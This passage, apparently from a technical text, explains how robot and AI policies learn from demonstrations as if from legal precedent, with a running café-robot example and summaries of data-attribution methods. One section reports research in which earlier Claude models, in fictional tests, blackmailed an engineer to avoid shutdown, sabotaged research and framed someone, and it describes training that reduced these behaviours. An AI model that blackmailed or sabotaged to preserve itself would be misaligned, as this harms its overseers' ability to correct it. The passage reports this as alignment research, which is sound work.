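Even a consistent collection of precedents may leave most situations undecided. Suppose a case has ten yes-or-no features, and each favours one of two actions if present and the other if absent. A precedent in which six features supported the chosen action and four opposed it forces that action only where the same six support it again. The other four can vary, so the precedent settles 16 of the 1,024 possible situations.

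Prakken says that these models don't address how to argue a case that the precedents leave open. CATO's arguments about substitution and cancellation are useful in such cases, though somebody has to judge them. Some preferences need no precedent. For example, a plaintiff who has formally waived confidentiality will lose on that issue even with a signed non-disclosure agreement. Otherwise, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe, judges have to state a preference of their own, perhaps by appealing to a value, such as life over property, and their decision becomes a precedent.

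A robot without the authority to do that can ask the owner. Suppose it asks about the customer who went to fetch sugar, and the owner tells it to leave the mug. The robot stores a precedent in which "full" outweighed "unattended". That precedent settles every other case of a full mug at an empty chair, whatever the mug's colour or position. It also settles cases where someone is sitting behind a full mug, since the customer's presence is another reason to leave it. Four of the sixteen situations remain open, those in which the mug is empty and somebody is still sitting there.

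## How people can specify which features matter

The café owner knows why the full mug stayed on the table, but the recording doesn't show the reason. A person can pass on that knowledge by pointing at the relevant objects, saying which situations are alike, explaining a decision, or judging a varied set of cases. These methods differ in how much effort they take and how much the system must still infer.

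### Pointing at what matters during a demonstration

In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person teaching a robot arm first sticks small cubes onto the relevant objects. Each cube has a printed pattern that lets the robot locate it by camera. The person also talks during the demonstration, saying things like "pick up the cup" or telling the robot to look at the light on the coffee machine.

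A video model draws a box around each object the person mentions, and the program adds boxes around objects with markers. The program then blacks out everything outside the boxes and paints over the markers in the images, so that the policy doesn't learn to depend on them.

Training has two phases. In the first, an encoder f turns the masked images into a short list of features. Some have to reproduce the markers' positions. The others have no preset meaning and are trained only to help the policy predict the demonstrator's actions. They can capture information that position markers can't, such as whether a light is on.

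In the second phase, the program freezes f and trains another encoder, c, to get the same features from the full image y as f gets from the masked image y′. It does this by minimising

sum over the recorded images of ‖f(y′) − c(y)‖²

After that, the robot doesn't need markers or speech. If c learns this perfectly, two scenes that differ only outside the boxes get identical features, so the distance between them is zero, as if the person had given everything outside the boxes a weight of zero.

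#### How well it worked

In one test, a real robot arm had to stir a pan of vegetables or scoop a pan of meat. In all 20 demonstrations, a tomato can stood nearby when the arm stirred, and a sauce bottle when it scooped. The researchers then rearranged the clutter. CIVIL did better than two other methods on this task and three other tasks.

Task-VIOLA, one of the other methods, also received the outlines of the relevant objects, but it succeeded less than 15% of the time on every task. Dai and colleagues suggest this was because its policy still had access to features of the whole image, and because it had to find the objects again while the robot was moving, which often failed once the gripper touched them. Telling a system which features matter may therefore help little if its training still lets it use all the others.

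In a user study, ten students taught the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes with markers and speech, including the time to attach the markers, and five minutes without them.

| | CIVIL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations per person in five minutes | about 9 | about 11 |
| Demonstrations used for training | 13 | 15 |
| Robot failed to pick up the cup | 15% | 48% |
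| Robot brought the cup to the machine | over 77% | about 40% |

Most of the gap arose at the first step, although the cup always started in the same place. Once the robot was holding the cup, it reached the machine about 91% of the time with CIVIL and 77% with behaviour cloning. The markers show what is relevant but also supply exact positions, so the study can't separate the benefit of knowing what matters from that of better measurements. The percentages come from only 27 trials per method, and eight of the ten students had worked with robots before.

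In a simulated test, the demonstrations showed a block on the left or right of a table, and the robot then had to pick up blocks in the middle too. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded in the middle, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. This result has a similar complication, because CIVIL had also trained on extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's position but not with actions. Some of these images probably showed the block in the middle.

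Having fewer features should also reduce the number of demonstrations a policy needs, though by less than Dai and colleagues state. They conclude that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features, d. In the linear model they analyse, the error variance of each estimated weight is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of recorded moments. The total variance is then proportional to d/N, so twice as many features need about twice as much data to keep the total variance the same.

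#### What pointing leaves open

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget an important object or mention an irrelevant one. Masking makes forgetting an object more harmful. If the café owner says only "leave this mug", the program blacks out the customer. The policy can still learn to leave full mugs, but it can't learn to leave mugs that are in front of people. Ordinary behaviour cloning would have kept the customer in the image.

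Pointing at an object also doesn't specify which of its properties matter. The box around the blue mug includes both the mug's colour and the coffee in it, so the agent has to infer from the recorded actions which one is relevant.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

People can't always list what they care about, but they may recognise it when they see it. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore show a person three robot movements and ask which two are most alike. Two movements may look quite different even though both stay close to the table and away from a laptop. Someone who cares about those distances will pair them.

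The answers train an encoder. If the person pairs P₁ with P₂ and leaves out N, the loss is

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero when each member of the pair is closer to the other than to N by at least the margin α.

The café robot's badly chosen weights show what one answer can do. Colour and side had a weight of 4 each, and contents and seat had a weight of 1 each. Suppose the owner looks at the white mug with a customer behind it (P₁) and the tables from demonstrations B (P₂) and A (N), and pairs the two full, attended mugs. With α = 1, the loss is

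max(8 − 2 + 1, 0) + max(8 − 10 + 1, 0) = 7

If training swaps the weights, the distance between the paired mugs falls to 2, their distances from A's mug become 8 and 10, and the loss is zero.

Raising only the seat's weight, from 1 to 9, would also bring the loss to zero. To find out whether contents also matter, someone has to ask the owner about a table that separates the two, such as one with a full mug at an empty seat. Such questions take less effort than demonstrations because the owner only has to look at pictures, and the engineer can choose the combinations.

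The answers show which features matter, but not whether the person prefers more or less of each. For example, an encoder that represents distance from the laptop doesn't show whether the robot should stay near it or keep away. Bobu and colleagues learn this preference separately, by asking the person to choose between two movements. The same encoder can then be used for people with different preferences.

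In simulation, a program answered the questions using four known features, so the researchers could compare what the encoder learned with the true features. For a robot arm, these were its height above the table, whether it held objects upright, and its distances from a laptop and a person. The encoder had to extract them from recordings of 2,037 numbers each. It matched the true features better than encoders trained without human answers or directly on people's preferences, and the preferences learned from its features generalised better.

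With real people, the improvement was statistically significant but much smaller. Bobu and colleagues put this down partly to how hard it was to judge the movements on a screen. Some participants also struggled to weigh one feature against another. If one pair of movements shares a height and another pair shares a distance from the laptop, the person has to decide which feature matters more, so the answer reflects a preference as well as a list of features.

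Goodman's problem arises here too, because people's judgments of similarity depend on their purpose. A café owner asked which mugs are alike may pair the full ones when thinking about clearing tables, but the white ones when thinking about replacing crockery. Stating the purpose would make the answers clearer, but the encoder would then suit fewer tasks.

DILL and Robota-Embed define in advance what counts as a match, whereas similarity questions let the people the robot will work for decide.

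### Letting a language model write the list

An engineer can save people's time by giving a language model the instruction "clear the tables" and asking which features should affect the robot's actions. The model would probably list what a mug contains and whether a customer is present. A program could then mask everything else, as CIVIL does, or treat the listed features as factors.

An instruction rarely includes the reasons behind a person's preferences, so the model has to rely on what usually matters. Bobu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a robot to carry a favourite mug low over the table so that it won't break if dropped. The robot can't infer this preference from the request for coffee or the look of the mug. Similarly, Dai and colleagues note that methods assuming colour and background are irrelevant can cause errors when a user wants the robot to pick objects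 of a particular colour.

A list can also be too long, and the harm depends on how the system uses it. In the factor test, an unnecessary factor mostly leads to unnecessary questions. If the list wrongly counts a mug being white as a reason to carry it, the white mug in front of the customer differs relevantly from the blue one in demonstration B, so the robot asks instead of leaving it. A missing factor is worse, because a precedent then seems to settle a case that it doesn't, so an engineer using the factor test should lean towards a longer list. With masking, a longer list is riskier, because an unnecessary object stays in the picture and a policy can come to rely on it.

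### Giving reasons along with examples

A language model can learn from both explanations and examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. In fictional tests, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of example answers, which is behaviour cloning with text.

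| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Claude does the right thing in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss the ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude behaves properly in both of the 30-million-token sets. The main difference is that the answers in the better set more often explain why the tempting action would be wrong, much as a court's opinion explains its ruling.

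The advice examples are much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. They still worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests, and the model trained on them did better in a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the tests improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour in such audits, so it mainly made the tests less informative.

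The quality of the explanations mattered more than the advice format. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no added examples.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, some of which describe a character's reasons. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

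*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct comparison. Models read documents about a specification of their intended behaviour before being fine-tuned on examples. Two models fine-tuned on identical examples could end up with different values if their specifications differed. Similarly, the cases that the café robot's demonstration B covered depended on the reason given with it.

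#### How far the reasons carry

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that explanations generalized further than bare examples, though mostly in older and smaller models and on a limited set of tests. They acknowledge that they can't rule out situations in which the model would still do harm, and don't fully understand why the methods work. Models seem to learn better from reasons than from actions alone, but they may still not act on those reasons in an unfamiliar setting.

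Training aimed at a test does sometimes carry over to other tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve scores on several public benchmarks at once. Their best methods also improved results on a benchmark they hadn't used and in audits with longer conversations. Aiming at several benchmarks may have helped, since a shortcut that raises the score on one is less likely to raise the scores on all of them.

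### Building a collection of judged cases

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed collecting people's judgements about particular cases to guide AI systems. They tried out parts of the process on requests for legal advice.

The researchers began with 33 requests, many of them from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed what kind of answer an AI system should give to each request and which features of the request affected their view. For the game company, the features included where it operates, whether any users are children, and whether its advertisers collect data too.

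GPT-4 then wrote new versions of a request by varying one of these features. For example, the advertisers might collect no data, collect it separately, or share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public correct the new cases and rate five kinds of response to each, from a refusal to a detailed answer. One of the five is a clarifying question, so the collection can record that a case is too unclear to decide.

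Varying one feature at a time separates features that usually occur together and keeps the number of cases manageable. With five features and three versions of each, one request produces 15 new cases, whereas covering every combination would take 243. But this method can miss features that matter only in combination, like the homework that stopped Emma's inattention from counting as misbehaviour.

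The experts explain their views in the workshops, but the public supplies only ratings. The finished cases therefore resemble court rulings without written reasons. A later user would know that a detailed answer was acceptable for the game company, but not which facts made it acceptable.

The collection stays outside the model, which Feng and colleagues see as an advantage because people can move it from one model to another. But the model still has to decide which cases resemble a new request, so Caputo's objection to guiding models with judged cases applies here.

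### Whether language models can find the distinctions

People would have less to specify if language models could reliably identify which differences between cases matter. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested whether they can, using CATO's factors and its hierarchy of legal concerns. Each of their three tasks used 253 pairs of invented cases, and every case had four factors.

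The first task was to list all the distinctions between a precedent and a new case. These distinctions are the relevant differences in the result model.

The second task gave the model one distinction and asked whether a lawyer could emphasise it, downplay it, or both. Suppose the café owner once left an empty mug on the table because there was a coat on the chair. The new table has no coat, but it has a half-read newspaper. A coat and a newspaper both suggest that the customer is coming back, so the robot can downplay the missing coat. But if the customer has said goodbye to the staff, that is strong evidence against a return. It blocks the weaker evidence of the newspaper and makes the missing coat a serious difference.

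The third task combined the first two. The model had to list every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer could emphasise and the other side couldn't downplay.

| Task | Accuracy across the models |
|---|---|
| List all distinctions | high |
| Judge one distinction | 65% to 92% |
| List all significant distinctions | 11% to 34% |

The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, gpt-oss-120b, and two versions of Qwen3, one of which doesn't reason at length before answering.

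Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counted a list as correct only if it was complete and had no extra items. A model that judged each distinction correctly 92% of the time, independently, would get all four right 72% of the time. With eight distinctions, the most that two such cases can have, it would get them all right 51% of the time. The best score was 34%, so the models also had trouble keeping track of the whole comparison.

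They produced more reasoning text for wrong answers than for right ones. Harder cases probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes.

All the models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best current ones can do. The test also began with the factors already listed, whereas a café robot would first have to recognise them in a camera image.

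The third task may not need a language model in practice, because Zhang and colleagues computed the correct answers with a short program that applies fixed rules to the factors and the hierarchy. An engineer could use a language model to suggest which factors are present, have a person check the doubtful ones, and use the program for the comparison.

### Adding features as cases arise

The main objection to specifying features is that nobody can list every relevant one in advance. Kutasov and colleagues similarly say that there are too many dangerous situations to train on each one. The café owner may remember to list coats and newspapers but forget to list a saucer on a mug, which means a customer is coming back.

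Courts have never had a complete list of exceptions either. They add them as cases come up, as they did with the recipient who borrowed against the trust property, and a café owner can do the same.

Suppose that in the robot's precedents, empty, unattended mugs are cleared and full mugs are left, attended or not. A customer then complains that the robot took an empty mug with a saucer on top, so the owner adds "saucer on top" to the factors as a reason to leave a mug. Counting colour and side, this raises the number of possible situations from 16 to 32. The precedents settle 20 of them. The other 12 are the eight in which an empty mug has a saucer on top and the four that were already unsettled, in which an empty mug without a saucer is in front of somebody.

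The owner then rules that the robot should leave the customer's empty mug. Under that precedent, a saucer outweighs both an empty mug and an empty chair, so one complaint and one ruling settle all eight saucer cases.

A robot has an advantage over a court here. A judgment usually preserves only the facts that somebody thought worth writing down, but a video from last year may show whether there was a saucer, so the owner can go back and label the old demonstrations. If the robot uses a store of cases, this means filling in one more column. A policy trained on masked images has to be retrained, starting from the unmasked originals.

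The reply works less well for rare features, because the robot can learn about them only after they turn up. If one table in 200 has a saucer on an empty mug, the robot has a 63% chance of seeing one in its first 200 tables and a 95% chance in its first 600. It would have to wait separately for each of the many other rare features. Losing a few drinks is tolerable if it helps complete the list, but in a hospital or on a motorway the first mistake could be fatal, so the engineer would have to stage unusual cases beforehand to find missing features.

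Someone also has to notice when a feature is missing, because the robot can't raise a factor that isn't on its list and has no opposing lawyer to point it out. When the list is incomplete, the robot will still be confident, because the precedents appear to have no relevant differences. The mistake may also go unreported, since a customer who comes back to an empty table may blame the staff or just order another coffee.

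## How to audit which demonstrations governed an action

The café robot took a full mug while the customer was away fetching sugar, and the café owner wants to know which recordings led it to do so. An engineer could list the recordings that most resemble the scene, or look for the recordings without which the robot would have acted differently.

The demonstrations that look most like the current scene can differ a lot from those that most influenced the action. Deleting a recording of an empty white mug may change nothing, even if it looks almost identical to the scene, because thirty others taught the robot the same thing, while a recording of someone stacking plates may have changed how the policy responds to crockery in general. Listing the most similar recordings is much easier, since it takes only an encoder and a search. But unless the robot uses that encoder to choose its actions,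 the list shows only how the encoder represents the recordings, not how the robot does.

### Removing a retrieved demonstration

If an agent retrieves demonstrations while it acts, its log shows which ones it received, but the agent may have ignored them. An engineer can check whether a retrieved demonstration affected the action by deleting it from the store and rerunning the agent from the same situation, without retraining.

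A language-model agent may act differently each time, so the engineer should run it several times with a given past case in its prompt and several times without it. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 18 of 20 runs with the case. If it still makes the mistake in 17 of 20 runs without the case, the case made little difference. If the count drops to 4, the case was largely responsible. When several retrieved cases support the same action, removing only one can leave the mistake in place, so the engineer should also try removing them together.

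### Estimating a demonstration's effect on training

If a policy's demonstrations are encoded in its weights, the same test requires retraining. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) report in *CUPID* that fine-tuning π0, the large robot policy from the camera-swapping experiment, took about 15 hours on two graphics processors. At that rate, leaving out each of 120 demonstrations in turn would take 1,800 hours, or 75 days, for a single task.

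Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(z_i; θ)

Now add a little extra weight ε to one example z, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ). The best parameters shift slightly, and so does anything that depends on them, such as the probability that the robot takes the mug. Call that quantity f. The influence of z on f is the rate at which f changes as ε increases from zero:

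influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The last term, the gradient of the loss on z, gives the direction in parameter space that would make the policy fit z worse, and the minus sign reverses it. H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how steeply the average loss curves in each direction. Where the curve is steeper, a change in parameters worsens the fit to the whole dataset more, so multiplying by the inverse of H gives the size of the shift. The first gradient converts the shift in parameters into a change in f. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is −influence / n.

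A policy with one parameter shows how this works. A robot learns how high to lift a mug by averaging four demonstrated heights of 10, 12, 12 and 18 cm, which gives θ = 13. The loss on each example is ½(θ − height)², so H is 1 and the gradient for the 18 cm lift is 13 − 18 = −5. If f is the learned height θ, the influence is 5, and the estimated effect of removing that demonstration is −5/4 = −1.25 cm. The average of the other three is 11.33 cm, so the actual drop is 1.67 cm. The estimate is too small because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight, and removing a quarter of the data is a large change. With 100 demonstrations and the same 5 cm gap, the estimated drop would be 0.050 cm and the actual drop 0.051 cm.

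### From single actions to success

You can't apply the formula directly to a robot's success rate, because success also depends on how the world responds to the robot's actions, and nobody has an equation for that. Agia and colleagues' method, CUPID, works around this problem in four steps.

1. Run the trained policy m times and record the return R of each run, which is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure.
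2. Take each action a′ that the robot chose in a situation s′, and each recorded pair (s, a) in the demonstrations. Estimate how extra weight on the recorded pair would change the log-probability of the robot's action. This is the action influence, I = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a).
3. For each run and each demonstration, add up the action influences over all their pairs, divide by the number of steps T, and multiply by R.
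4. Average the results over the runs.

For a demonstration ξ, this gives

score(ξ) = (1/m) Σ_runs (R/T) Σ_(s′,a′) Σ_(s,a) I((s′, a′), (s, a))

where the two inner sums cover the steps of the run and the steps of the demonstration. The method needs no model of the world because the log-probability of a whole run is a sum of terms for the policy's choices and terms for the world's responses. Only the first kind depends on θ, so the others drop out of the gradient.

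Here is an invented example with three runs of the café robot. The entries are the sums from step 3 before multiplying by R.

| | Leaves a full mug (R = 1) | Takes a full mug (R = −1) | Clears an empty mug (R = 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration A: empty mug, carried to the sink | −1 | 5 | 4 | −0.67 |
| Demonstration B: full mug, left alone | 3 | −3 | −1 | 1.67 |

The engineer needs only the middle column to explain the one mistake. It shows that demonstration A made the policy more likely to take the full mug, and B made it less likely. The final score measures whether a demonstration helps the policy overall. A's score is negative because the policy learned too broad a lesson from it, even though the owner did nothing wrong in the recording.

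#### Influence against resemblance on RoboMimic

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three tasks from RoboMimic, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. Each task has 300 quality-labeled demonstrations by people of differing skill. One competing method used nearly the same formula but replaced the action influence with the similarity between the two situations and counted only successful runs. It did consistently worse than CUPID, which is good evidence that influence provides information that similarity doesn't. Successful and failed runs often pass through similar situations, so similarity doesn't separate them well.

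Another method, DemInf, picked demonstrations with higher quality labels than CUPID did, but policies trained on CUPID's choices did as well or better. CUPID-Quality, which also penalises demonstrations with erratic influence scores, achieved the highest success rates. It beat selection by the true quality labels in three of five comparisons. On the hardest task, it outperformed a published policy with fewer than a third of the demonstrations.

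The benefit of removing demonstrations depended on the task. About 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube, but on the square-nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

#### The bookshelf

A further experiment included a misleading cue of the kind described under causal confusion. A real robot arm had to take a book off a shelf, pulling horizontally if the book stood alone and vertically if another book lay on top, so that the upper book wouldn't fall.

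| Recordings | Another book on top | Background | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | no | white | horizontal |
| 20 | yes | white | vertical |
| 40 | yes | dark | vertical |

Three-quarters of the demonstrations with a white background show a horizontal pull. When Agia and colleagues tested the policy against a white background, it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). After CUPID curated the demonstrations, the success rate rose to 21 of 25 (84%). The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain with so few trials.

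CUPID gave low scores to horizontal pulls against a white background, and filtering them out left a more balanced dataset. The other methods did not detect the problem. DemInf and CUPID-Quality scored the horizontal pulls higher because they varied less, and barely improved on the original policy. Demo-SCORE, which trains a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones, seems to have associated failure with the book on top, since the failed runs had that in common. Discarding demonstrations on that basis would strengthen the correlation with the background.

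Still, the influence scores don't show that the background was the cause. The 60 recordings share a lone book, a white background and a horizontal pull, and any of these could explain why they raised the probability of the wrong movement. The researchers knew the background was the cause because they had arranged the backgrounds. An engineer who didn't know this would have to change the background and see whether the robot's movement changed.

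CUPID can also work from failures alone. In another task, 80 demonstrations showed sliding a recycling bin under a shelf, and 40 showed picking it up and moving it first. Agia and colleagues then shifted the bin's weight so that sliding no longer worked. The policy always slid the bin, so it failed every time. With the demonstrations CUPID selected, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) therefore presents CUPID as a way to diagnose failures after deployment as well as to choose data.

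### Scoring large collections

CUPID's runs take a lot of work on a real robot. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each recording by its effect on how well the policy predicts the actions in a few held-out demonstrations of the target task. It treats a policy's performance as the sum of the scores of the recordings it was trained on. One way to find the scores is to train policies on random subsets of the recordings and fit the scores to the results. If policies trained on recordings A and B, A and C, and B and C have performances of 60, 40 and 70, the scores must be 15 for A, 45 for B and 25 for C. For large policies, this takes too much training, so *DataMIL* computes the scores by differentiating through the training process.

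DataMIL's selections show that resemblance can be a poor guide to a demonstration's influence. For the Tiago robot, which does not appear in the prior dataset, DataMIL selected useful recordings of robots that look quite different. Its highest- and lowest-ranked recordings also typically looked alike, often coming from the same robot or dataset. Dass and colleagues explain that similar situations can come with very different actions, some helpful and some harmful.

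If the target demonstrations contain a misleading cue like the brake light, DataMIL may favor recordings that reinforce it, because it measures prediction instead of success. On the task where Dass and colleagues compared the two measures, selecting by prediction led to only slightly lower success than selecting by real runs.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, also use held-out demonstrations but combine the effects differently. A recorded grasp should help with grasping but may not affect carrying, so averaging its effect over a whole task mostly adds noise. They score each recorded moment by its largest effect on any held-out moment, then use the average score across each recording to decide whether to keep or discard all of it. A drawback of taking the largest effect is that a moment can score well even if it makes the policy worse elsewhere.

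They tested this on 100 successful and 100 failed recordings of a simulated arm putting a can in a bin. Of the data their method kept, 99.4% came from successful recordings, compared with 67.8% for Behavior Retrieval and 56.9% for FlowRetrieval, the two similarity methods described earlier. They also had a real robot pick up and place a banana, given only recordings of other objects. It succeeded 93.3% of the time with their method and 20% of the time with Behavior Retrieval.

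*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made it practical to compute influence for policies with billions of parameters. It compresses the gradients layer by layer and keeps only the main directions of the Hessian, which cut the computation for 50 tasks from 8,055 to 26 GPU-hours. A single ranking over many tasks tends to favour tasks with strong gradients, so ATHENA ranks each demonstration by its effect on its own task and by its effect on the others, then multiplies the two ranks.

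When trained on the two-thirds of the data that ATHENA kept, a policy succeeded 68% of the time on six real tasks, compared with 60% when trained on all the data and 50% when trained on a random two-thirds. The 150 trials per policy are enough to show that ATHENA beat random selection, but not that it beat using all the data.

#### Demonstrations that repeat each other

All these scores rate demonstrations one at a time. If two demonstrations help with the same situation, the second may add little once the engineer has chosen the first. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping a demonstration's separate effects on each run instead of only their total. Suppose demonstrations A and B each have effects of 3, 0 and 0 on three successful runs, and C has effects of 0, 3 and 0. All three total 3, so CUPID gives them the same score. TUCO splits each list into a part that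 reflects the total and a remainder that shows which runs the demonstration affected most. It would pair A with C rather than B, because B's remainder is the same as A's.

Zhu and colleagues used it to choose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations to add to 10 real ones. Each success rate below comes from 40 trials with a real robot.

| How the simulated demonstrations were chosen | Average (%) | CupCake (%) | StackCube (%) | Peg (%) |
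|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUCO | 85.8 | 100 | 75 | 82.5 |
| CUPID | 73.3 | 80 | 65 | 75 |
| DataMIL | 62.5 | 100 | 65 | 22.5 |
| Similarity to successful runs | 38.3 | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| At random | 25.8 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| All 1,200 | 25.8 | 20 | 40 | 17.5 |

Similarity was no better than chance on Peg and StackCube but much better on CupCake, so it carries some information about what will help. TUCO's lead over CUPID was smaller in simulation, averaging 2.1 points.

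### How far to trust an influence score

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Training a large network rarely ends at such a point, but Agia and colleagues assume the formula still applies. They also compress the gradients and use a single trained policy, although they expect averaging over several would be more accurate.

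Auditing a diffusion policy requires another approximation because its exact action probabilities are hard to compute. Agia and colleagues rejected the most obvious substitute for these probabilities, partly because the demonstrations it ranked as most influential rarely looked like the robot's situation. Judging influence by resemblance is risky, since it would count against a demonstration that influenced the robot but showed a very different scene. The substitute they chose has better support. Earlier research on diffusion models found that its estimates corresponded more closely to real changes after retraining.

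Estimates of which demonstrations mattered are also noisy. Dass and colleagues found scores for single examples unreliable, because training uses each one only a few times, so they score groups of examples instead. CUPID's rankings settled after 25 to 50 runs on the two easier RoboMimic tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest. When Lee and colleagues repeated their ranking with three random seeds, the agreement was 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for Behavior Retrieval. Even at 0.77, an auditor who reran the analysis would see some recordings change rank.

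Influence scores also ignore interactions between demonstrations. If thirty recordings taught the robot to clear white mugs, removing any one of them would have only a small effect, and the sum of their scores may be a poor estimate of the effect of removing all thirty.

The engineer can check a ranking by retraining the policy a few times, for example five times without the ten recordings ranked as most favouring the mistake and five times without ten random ones. At 15 hours each, the ten runs take 150 hours instead of 1,800. If both groups of policies take the customer's coffee equally often, the ranking hasn't identified the cause.

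### Changing one feature at a time

To test a similarity metric directly, an engineer can set up a pair of situations that differ in a single feature and compare the demonstrations the metric selects for each. The selection should change if the feature is relevant, such as whether a mug is full, but not if it is irrelevant, such as the mug's colour.

A metric can respond to a difference that doesn't matter or miss one that does, and each kind of pair reveals one of these errors. In an invented audit of the café robot, the engineer photographs 180 pairs that differ only in colour, side of the table or lighting, and 20 that differ only in contents or seat. There are more pairs with irrelevant changes because those changes are easier to stage.

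| Metric | Irrelevant change, selection stayed the same | Relevant change, selection changed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First encoder | 171 of 180 | 5 of 20 | 88% |
| Second encoder | 153 of 180 | 18 of 20 | 85.5% |
| Always selects demonstration A | 180 of 180 | 0 of 20 | 90% |

The first encoder is more accurate overall, but it misses 75% of the relevant changes, while the second misses 10%. The first wrongly responds to 5% of the irrelevant changes and the second to 15%. A metric that ignores its input has higher overall accuracy than either encoder, because most of the pairs call for no change. The engineer should report the two error rates separately and decide how many wrong responses to irrelevant changes to accept in order to avoid taking one customer's coffee.

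Separate results for each feature are even more useful. If all five of the first encoder's correct responses came from the ten pairs that varied the seat, it never responded to a change in the mug's contents. But ten pairs is a small sample, and an encoder that responds to changes in contents 26% of the time would still miss all ten pairs that varied them in about one in twenty audits.

The engineer also has to define what counts as a change in the selected demonstrations. Swapping one recording of an empty mug for a nearly identical one is harmless, and moving from one "carry" recording to another doesn't help if the mug is now full. Comparing the actions in the selected demonstrations is usually better than comparing the recordings themselves. Real photographs are safer than edited ones, because editing can leave traces that the encoder responds to. Since some features matter only in combination,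 the engineer should repeat each change to the scene in several settings.

The same pairs can test the robot's behaviour. Yang and colleagues tested an agent this way by adding a meaningless tag to maths problems and counting the agent's searches. If the selected demonstrations stay the same but the action changes, the policy is responding to something the metric doesn't measure.

A paired test covers only the features that somebody thought to vary. The café robot could pass every test of colour, side and lighting but still choose its precedents by the pattern on the tablecloth.

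### Treating the dataset as a body of precedent

An engineer could use the factor-based models of precedent to audit an agent without looking inside it. For each action, the engineer checks whether the demonstrations force it, force the opposite, or leave the choice open. In a log of 100 decisions about mugs, the robot might have done what the demonstrations forced in 70, contradicted them in 4, and acted without a governing precedent in 26. The 4 are mistakes if the demonstrations are sound. In the 26, the robot should have asked the owner, even if its choices turned out well.

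The demonstrations themselves need checking first, because they may contradict one another. In a paper on a fortiori reasoning, which argues that whatever held in one case must hold in a stronger one, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, treat the rows of ordinary datasets as legal cases. A row is inconsistent if another row forces the opposite outcome for it. The consistency of a dataset is

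100 × (1 − inconsistent rows / all rows)

The calculation depends on which outcome each feature favours. The researchers used a program to infer this from the data, either from each feature's own correlation with the outcome or from a logistic regression on all the features together.

| Dataset | Rows | Consistency using correlation (%) | Consistency using regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a phone company | 7,010 | 59.2 | 95.6 |
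| University admissions | 500 | 80.2 | 91.2 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 5,873 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| COMPAS, age and past offences only | 1,342 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| The same, relabelled by a rule | 907 | 100 | 100 |
| Dutch law on compensation for damage | 1,024 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Invented welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1 | 48.5 |
| Welfare benefit, four features | 32,876 | 67.3 | 66 |

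#### What lowers the figure

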